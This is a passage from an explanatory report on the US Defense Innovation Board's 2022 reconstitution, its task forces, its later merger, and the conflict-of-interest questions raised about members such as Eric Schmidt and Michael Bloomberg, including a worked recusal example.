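The board also lost people who had studied how organizations recruit and keep staff. Grant, an organizational psychologist, had presented the statistics behind the 2020 proposal on remote work, and Levine, a Facebook executive, had argued for long-term changes in personnel policy.

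In return, the board gained people who knew how the Pentagon spends money and how Congress controls it. According to Reilly, Roper had changed the Air Force's small-business research programs to attract companies new to military work. He had let companies propose their own solutions to military problems and created larger follow-on awards to help prototypes reach production. This experience matters if contracts and budgets are the main reason good technology fails to reach the military, but it is less useful for technical problems, such as deciding whether an AI system is reliable enough to use.

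The new DIB moved partly toward the formula that Blank, Shah and Felter had proposed. It had more people who knew the bureaucracy, though these were former officials rather than current staff. It also had less of the recent technical insight that the three men wanted.

This shift came from the choices that Austin and his advisers made. The charter did not require it, since the same qualifications would have admitted another group of researchers. The board had only eight members and room for up to 20, so later appointments could have restored some of the balance. The next appointee, announced in January 2023, was Charles Phillips, co-founder of the investment firm Recognize.

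### The first meeting

The notice for the October meeting appeared on Friday 14 October, for a meeting the following Monday, and anyone who wanted to watch had to register by noon that Friday. Federal rules normally require 15 days' notice, but the Department of Defense waived this, citing circumstances beyond the control of the board's designated federal officer, who calls and supervises its meetings. Some people would have known earlier, since Reilly mentions an event notice on LinkedIn, but the department had still not released the members' names when she published her list on the morning of the meeting.

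The board met in private from noon until 3:45 p.m. and then held a public session online, scheduled for one hour. The public session in September 2020 had lasted two and a half hours. The department said it closed the first part because members needed to discuss classified material. Austin briefed the members on his priorities, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon announces new members of Defense Innovation Board*. The agenda also included presentations by officials on the National Defense Strategy, the department's critical technology areas and its plans for digital modernization.

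The members made no recommendations that day. In public, they mostly talked about how difficult it was to do business with the Pentagon. Mullen said he was struck, after a decade outside government, by how "impenetrable" the department was for a new company, according to Breaking Defense's *Defense Innovation Board to tackle Pentagon's investment strategy, inform S&T design* (2022). Hoffman said private investors needed to know what kind of customer the department would be, and that it had to work on timescales that small companies could survive. Roper said the Pentagon's long budget process was a poor fit for young companies, which need frequent funding.

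### The first two assignments

Laughlin announced at the public session that Austin wanted the board to examine the department's relationship with investment capital and to contribute to its science and technology strategy. Heidi Shyu, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, put both assignments in writing on 15 December. Austin then appointed the task forces on the advice of Shyu and Bloomberg, according to the Department of Defense (2023):

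- Roper chaired the group on strategic investment capital, with Gordon, Hoffman and Phillips.
- Thornberry chaired the group on the strategy, with Barabino, Mullen and Swann.

Every member except Bloomberg therefore had a place on exactly one task force.

Shyu asked the investment group which existing government partnerships the department should expand or change, what new efforts it could start, and which critical technologies needed more private money. Defense Daily reported that she wanted the answers to cover every stage from early development to large-scale production. The board had six months to send its recommendations to Austin.

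Austin had already begun to act on the subject on 1 December, two weeks before Shyu's memo, when he created the Office of Strategic Capital to help companies with important defense technologies attract private investment. The office was exploring loans and loan guarantees, whereas the Pentagon had mostly relied on grants and contracts. Because the office belonged to Shyu's organization, the board was advising on a program run by its own sponsor, and the board's recommendations went to the Secretary through her. This made the advice more likely to reach people who could use it, but it also gave Shyu an interest in the board's conclusions. There is no sign that she tried to influence them.

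The other assignment came from the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2022, which required a National Defense Science and Technology Strategy. One Inside Defense report described the task force's job as advising on the strategy's development, while another described it as assessing the strategy. Members would have more influence if they helped shape the document than if they reviewed it afterward. The strategy was still unpublished at the end of January 2023, so they had at least some opportunity to affect it.

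The board received this assignment just after losing most of its scientists. Barabino was the only one of the four with a career in engineering research and education. Thornberry's group was better equipped to judge whether Congress would fund a strategy and whether the armed services would follow it. At the October meeting, Thornberry had argued that the strategy would have to be much broader than one written 15 years earlier and cover cyber operations, biological research and the use of new technology in disinformation.

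Both groups were still at an early stage when the board held its second meeting on 31 January and 1 February 2023. Swann gave initial observations on the strategy, and Roper invited companies to share their views on working with the Pentagon (HSToday, 2023). The new board had not yet issued any recommendations, more than two years after the old board last met in public.

### The board after 2022

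Bloomberg left on 14 January 2025, six days before President Trump's second inauguration. Hoffman, Thornberry and Mullen also resigned, leaving six members, according to Breaking Defense's *Despite high-profile exits, most Defense Business, Innovation Boards intact*. Maher's *Pentagon orders sweeping cuts of DOD advisory group members* (2025) reports that in April, Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth ordered the removal of all advisory committee members whom neither the President nor Congress had appointed, though his deputy could make individual exceptions. On 29 January 2026, Hegseth approved the DIB's merger with the Defense Science Board. The Department of War, as the administration now calls the Pentagon, announced the merger in *War Department Boards Merge to Form New Science, Technology and Innovation Board* (2026). It later listed 33 members of the merged board, including Christopher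 Miller, the former acting Secretary whose late appointments had helped prompt Austin's order.

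## Conflicts of interest and financial disclosure

Many DIB members ran, advised or invested in companies that sold technology to the Pentagon or hoped to. Carter had recruited them for that experience, so the department could hardly exclude everyone with a stake in defense technology. It relied on federal ethics law, which lets outside experts keep their investments but bars them from working on certain matters.

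### The rules for members

The main rule is section 208 of title 18 of the US Code, a criminal statute that bars special government employees from taking part "personally and substantially" in any "particular matter" that would have a direct and predictable effect on their finances. Violators face up to five years in prison or a civil fine of up to $110,107 for each violation, according to a letter to Austin from Senator Elizabeth Warren (2022), a member of the Armed Services Committee.

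Federal ethics regulations limit the key term "particular matter" to matters that focus on specific people or companies, or on an identifiable group such as a single industry. The term excludes broad policy that affects a large and varied set of interests. Much of the DIB's advice, such as its advice on recruiting technical staff, concerned this kind of policy.

The Department of Defense's *Cautionary Guidance & Disqualification Statement* (2025), a form for members of the DIB's successor to sign, explains what counts as a financial interest. The form is newer than the events here but is based on the statute that applied then. Members must count the interests of a spouse, minor child or business partner, and those of any organization they work for, help direct or are negotiating to join. Shares in a company create a conflict once the family owns more than $15,000 worth. Members with money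 in a private investment fund have a conflict over both the fund and the companies it owns, and the form gives no minimum amount.

A member with a conflict can recuse themselves from the matter, sell the investment causing the conflict, or ask for a written waiver. The appointing official can grant a waiver to an advisory committee member by certifying that the government's need for the member's services outweighs the potential conflict. The department must release waivers on request, though it can withhold some details.

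Members also report their finances to the department's ethics officials. Senior federal officials generally file public reports, while special government employees who work 60 days or fewer a year generally file confidential ones, which the public cannot obtain. Because the DIB held only about four public meetings a year, most members would normally have filed confidentially.

Members who serve more than 60 days in a year also may not represent outside parties before the government on contracts and similar matters pending in the department. Those who serve fewer days are exempt from the usual one-year ban on contacting their former agency about official business, according to a Common Dreams article on Warren's later criticism of another Pentagon office.

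### A worked example

A member might own $40,000 of shares in a cloud computing company while the board prepares advice on the Pentagon's software. That holding is well above the threshold, so whether the member can take part depends on which recommendations the board is considering.

| Draft recommendation | Can the member take part? |
| --- | --- |
| Give a contract to the member's company | No, because it concerns a specific company |
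| Move the department's data to the large commercial cloud providers | Probably not, because it would benefit a small, identifiable group that includes the company |
| Train more of the department's staff to write software | Yes, because it is broad policy with no direct effect on the company |

A member who has to be recused must stay out of drafting and debate as well as the vote. The member could avoid recusal by selling most of the shares that create the conflict before the work begins, or by getting a waiver.

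The advice about commercial providers is the hard case, since a lawyer could argue that modernizing an entire department's computing is broad policy. *How Amazon and Silicon Valley Seduced the Pentagon* (Bandler, Tsui and Burke, 2019), an investigation by ProPublica and Fortune, reports that Schmidt gave similar advice when he urged James Mattis, President Trump's first Secretary of Defense, to embrace cloud computing. Google sold cloud services, and Schmidt was executive chairman of its parent company until December 2017.

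### The case against Schmidt

In a letter of 13 December 2022, Warren asked Austin about reports that Schmidt had used two government positions "to further his own personal financial interests." Schmidt held these positions on the DIB and the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Congress created in 2018 to advise the government on AI. He led the NSCAI until it closed in October 2021, and chaired both bodies for part of that time.

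The letter drew on press reports and presented no new evidence. A main source was *How Google's former CEO Eric Schmidt helped write A.I. laws in Washington* (Javers, 2022), an October CNBC article about the NSCAI. Javers counted more than 50 investments in AI companies that Schmidt "and entities connected to him" made while he chaired the commission. Schmidt made only a handful directly, and most came from venture capital firms that he and his family foundation partly financed.

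The table lists the companies that Warren named. Innovation Endeavors is Schmidt's venture capital firm.

| Company | Schmidt's interest | Government business | Connection to the DIB |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google | Executive chairman of its parent company, and a large shareholder | $17 million subcontract for Project Maven, which used AI to analyze drone video | He chaired the DIB when Google won the work |
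| Rebellion Defense | Investment by Innovation Endeavors | Air Force contracts worth up to $950 million | He invested while chairing the DIB |
| Duality Technologies | Investment by Innovation Endeavors | Contracts with the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA | None given; Warren dates the contracts by his NSCAI role |
| Beacon | Personal investment, five months after he joined the NSCAI | None named | He chaired the DIB at the time, but Beacon makes software for freight shippers |

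The largest sums in the letter concern the NSCAI. That commission called for the government to double its spending on AI research to $32 billion a year, and some of the laws it drafted passed word for word. The DIB had no comparable influence over Congress.

The investments and contracts are well documented, but neither Warren nor Javers showed that Schmidt took part in a decision to hire any of these companies, or that advice from the DIB led to a contract. The $950 million was a ceiling, and Rebellion was only one of the companies the Air Force selected, according to the Revolving Door Project, a group critical of Schmidt.

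Javers found no indication that Schmidt had broken any ethics rules. Walter Shaub, a former director of the Office of Government Ethics, told him that the investments were "absolutely a conflict of interest" but "technically legal." They could be both because section 208 does not forbid someone from investing in an industry while giving the government general advice about it. Shaub thought Schmidt should have published his holdings or stopped investing in AI while he led the commission.

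Rebellion is a more serious case for the DIB than Beacon or Duality. Schmidt personally invested in Rebellion about a month after leaving the board of Google's parent in June 2019, and he joined Rebellion's board, according to The New York Times' *'I Could Solve Most of Your Problems'* (2020). That October, the DIB approved its ethical principles for military AI. The principles applied to the whole department and probably counted as broad policy, but Schmidt was then a director of a company that sold military AI.

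### Google and the board's ethics officer

The best evidence of a problem at the DIB itself concerns Google. In 2016, Schmidt visited an Air Force base in Nevada and watched staff monitor drone video by eye. Just over a year later, Google won its Maven subcontract to automate that kind of work. On another visit, Schmidt learned that Amazon supplied the cloud services for a data project and asked whether the staff had considered other providers.

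Roma Laster, the federal employee responsible for ensuring the board followed the rules, recorded that question as a "point of concern." She also asked how to apply a directive from Mattis that gave members wide freedom to travel and talk to staff. Three members then had ties to Google and two to United Technologies, a large defense contractor. Bandler and colleagues, relying largely on a grievance Laster filed, report that Schmidt threatened to go over her head to Mattis and that her superiors told her never to speak to Schmidt again. The department removed her from the board in November 2017 and later denied the grievance.

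This doesn't prove that Schmidt helped Google win business. Someone whose job was to find out how the Pentagon used technology could reasonably ask about other suppliers. The treatment of Laster is more troubling, if her account is right. Outsiders can't check confidential disclosures for conflicts, so the system depends on officials like her.

### The replies

Schmidt has consistently said he followed the rules. "Everybody is rule-bound at the Pentagon, and we are too," he told The New York Times. A spokesperson told CNBC in 2022 that he had "given full compliance on everything," and people close to him said he had disclosed his investments to the government in a confidential filing, which would have informed officials but not the public.

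Schmidt told the Times that he had encouraged the Pentagon to pursue Maven but had no part in its choice of Google. He also said he had avoided discussions of Maven because of the conflict rules. He may have supported the idea early on and stepped back once Google was involved, but the article does not give the dates needed to confirm this. Schmidt said he had not urged the Pentagon to buy from Rebellion, and the company's chief executive said Schmidt advised it only on hiring and growth.

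Josh Marcuse, the board's executive director under Schmidt, called Schmidt "scrupulous and diligent" about avoiding conflicts. Marcuse was working for Google by then, which weakens the endorsement. A commenter in the Defense Innovation Board's *DIB Public Meeting September 15, 2020 Public Comments* (2020) complained about Marcuse's move and asked the board to clarify its conflict standards for civil servants.

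The Pentagon declined to comment to the Times on Schmidt's work. It had earlier told Bandler and colleagues that his access under Mattis was "no more and no less" than under Carter. A spokesperson for Mattis said board members needed the access to do their job.

Warren asked Austin ten questions and requested answers by 17 January 2023. She wanted to know whether Schmidt or other members had received waivers, and whether the department had asked anyone to sell investments or required recusals. The answers would show how well the rules worked, but it is unclear whether the department provided them.

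### Warren's requests before the board returned

Warren had raised conflicts of interest much earlier, in a letter to Austin on 22 March 2021, while the DIB was suspended. She wrote that she strongly supported his decision to halt the boards and dismiss their members. Most of the examples in Warren (2021) were Miller's appointees, but she added that members from both parties had had undisclosed conflicts, and cited the ProPublica investigation of the DIB. She had introduced an ethics bill in 2019, and urged Austin to adopt its relevant parts without waiting for Congress to pass it.

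The table compares her requests with the DIB's charter renewal notice of April 2022 and the eight people on the board that October.

| Request | Result at the DIB |
| --- | --- |
| Members who comply with all ethics rules | The law already required this; the notice also calls for deliberation "free from conflict of interest" |
| Qualified professionals, not partisan loyalists | Largely met; Bloomberg had run for president as a Democrat, and Thornberry was a former Republican congressman |
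| Strict conflict-of-interest and recusal requirements | No specific new requirement in the notice |
| Limits on work for foreign governments and companies | None in the notice |
| Disclosure of lobbying by members and of members | None in the notice |
| Members who reflect the country's diversity | A general sentence on diversity in the notice; two of the eight members were women, compared with four of 13 in September 2020 |

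The Federal Register notice is a summary, and the department may have set stricter rules elsewhere. But in December 2022 Warren asked whether the review had changed any policy or guidance for members, so she apparently knew of no such change.

Congress tightened one conflict-of-interest rule in the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2022, which barred members from matters involving a company that had employed them in the previous two years, unless they had written authorization. The general ethics rule on former employers covers only one year. The stricter rule applied to the board chaired by Michael Bloomberg, since it was enacted after Eric Schmidt's time as chair.

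### The objections to Bloomberg

Soon after Bloomberg's nomination, Max Moran of the Revolving Door Project looked for his financial disclosures and found none. Bloomberg was due to file a public report as a presidential candidate, but he obtained two extensions and left the race on 4 March 2020, 16 days before the final deadline. This was legal. Moran argued in The American Prospect that Bloomberg should now publish all his investments, since the public could not tell whether he had a conflict of interest.

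The missing report is not evidence of a conflict, and Moran did not identify a defense investment. His complaint about secrecy is stronger, because Bloomberg's holdings would probably have stayed private even if he had joined the DIB.

Guermantes Lailari, a retired US Air Force officer, objected to Michael Bloomberg's business in China. In *The DOD-Bloomberg security blooper*, published in The Sunday Guardian, he cited an estimate that Bloomberg L.P. had 2,000 to 2,500 financial data terminals there in 2014, at $20,000 a year each. That is $40 million to $50 million, or roughly half a percent of the company's revenue that year. Lailari also pointed to a Bloomberg bond index that was steering an estimated $150 billion from investors to Chinese borrowers, reports that the company's news service had dropped an investigation of Chinese leaders' wealth, and Michael Bloomberg's 2019 remark that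 Xi Jinping was "not a dictator."

Lailari suggested on this basis that Bloomberg might warn Chinese contacts about American weapons research. He gave no evidence for that, and it is a much more serious charge than having customers in China. The more plausible concern is that a chair whose company needed Beijing's goodwill might be cautious about advice that would anger the Chinese government. Section 208 deals poorly with this pressure because the advice's effect on the company would be hard to predict.

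Security vetting is a separate check, and it had stopped an appointment before. In August 2017, the department canceled the swearing-in of Jeff Bezos, the head of Amazon, as a DIB member a few hours before it was due to start. He had not completed the background check for a security clearance, although Amazon said it had been told he did not need one. Bloomberg was sworn in, so he presumably passed whatever checks the department required.

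Moran also noted that Bloomberg was not an AI scientist or ethicist. The department had chosen him as a manager, which the charter allowed. According to Defense One, Kirby said Bloomberg would give the department access to the "best and brightest minds" through the experts he would lead. That was a reasonable answer for a chair, but it depended on the other members, few of whom were technical researchers.

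No ethics agreement, waiver or list of recusals for Bloomberg appears to have become public before Austin swore him in. Nominees for senior Pentagon posts face a different process. For example, the Office of Government Ethics (2025) published a letter in which the nominee for Under Secretary for Research and Engineering promised to stay out of matters affecting the nominee's own finances. The Senate must confirm an under secretary but not a DIB chair.

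Two of the four members of the new board's task force on investment capital, Phillips and Hoffman, had business interests in technology, which soon raised a question about conflicts of interest. General advice on attracting investors would probably count as broad policy. But naming particular technologies could benefit a small group of companies, and members with money in those companies might have had to recuse themselves.
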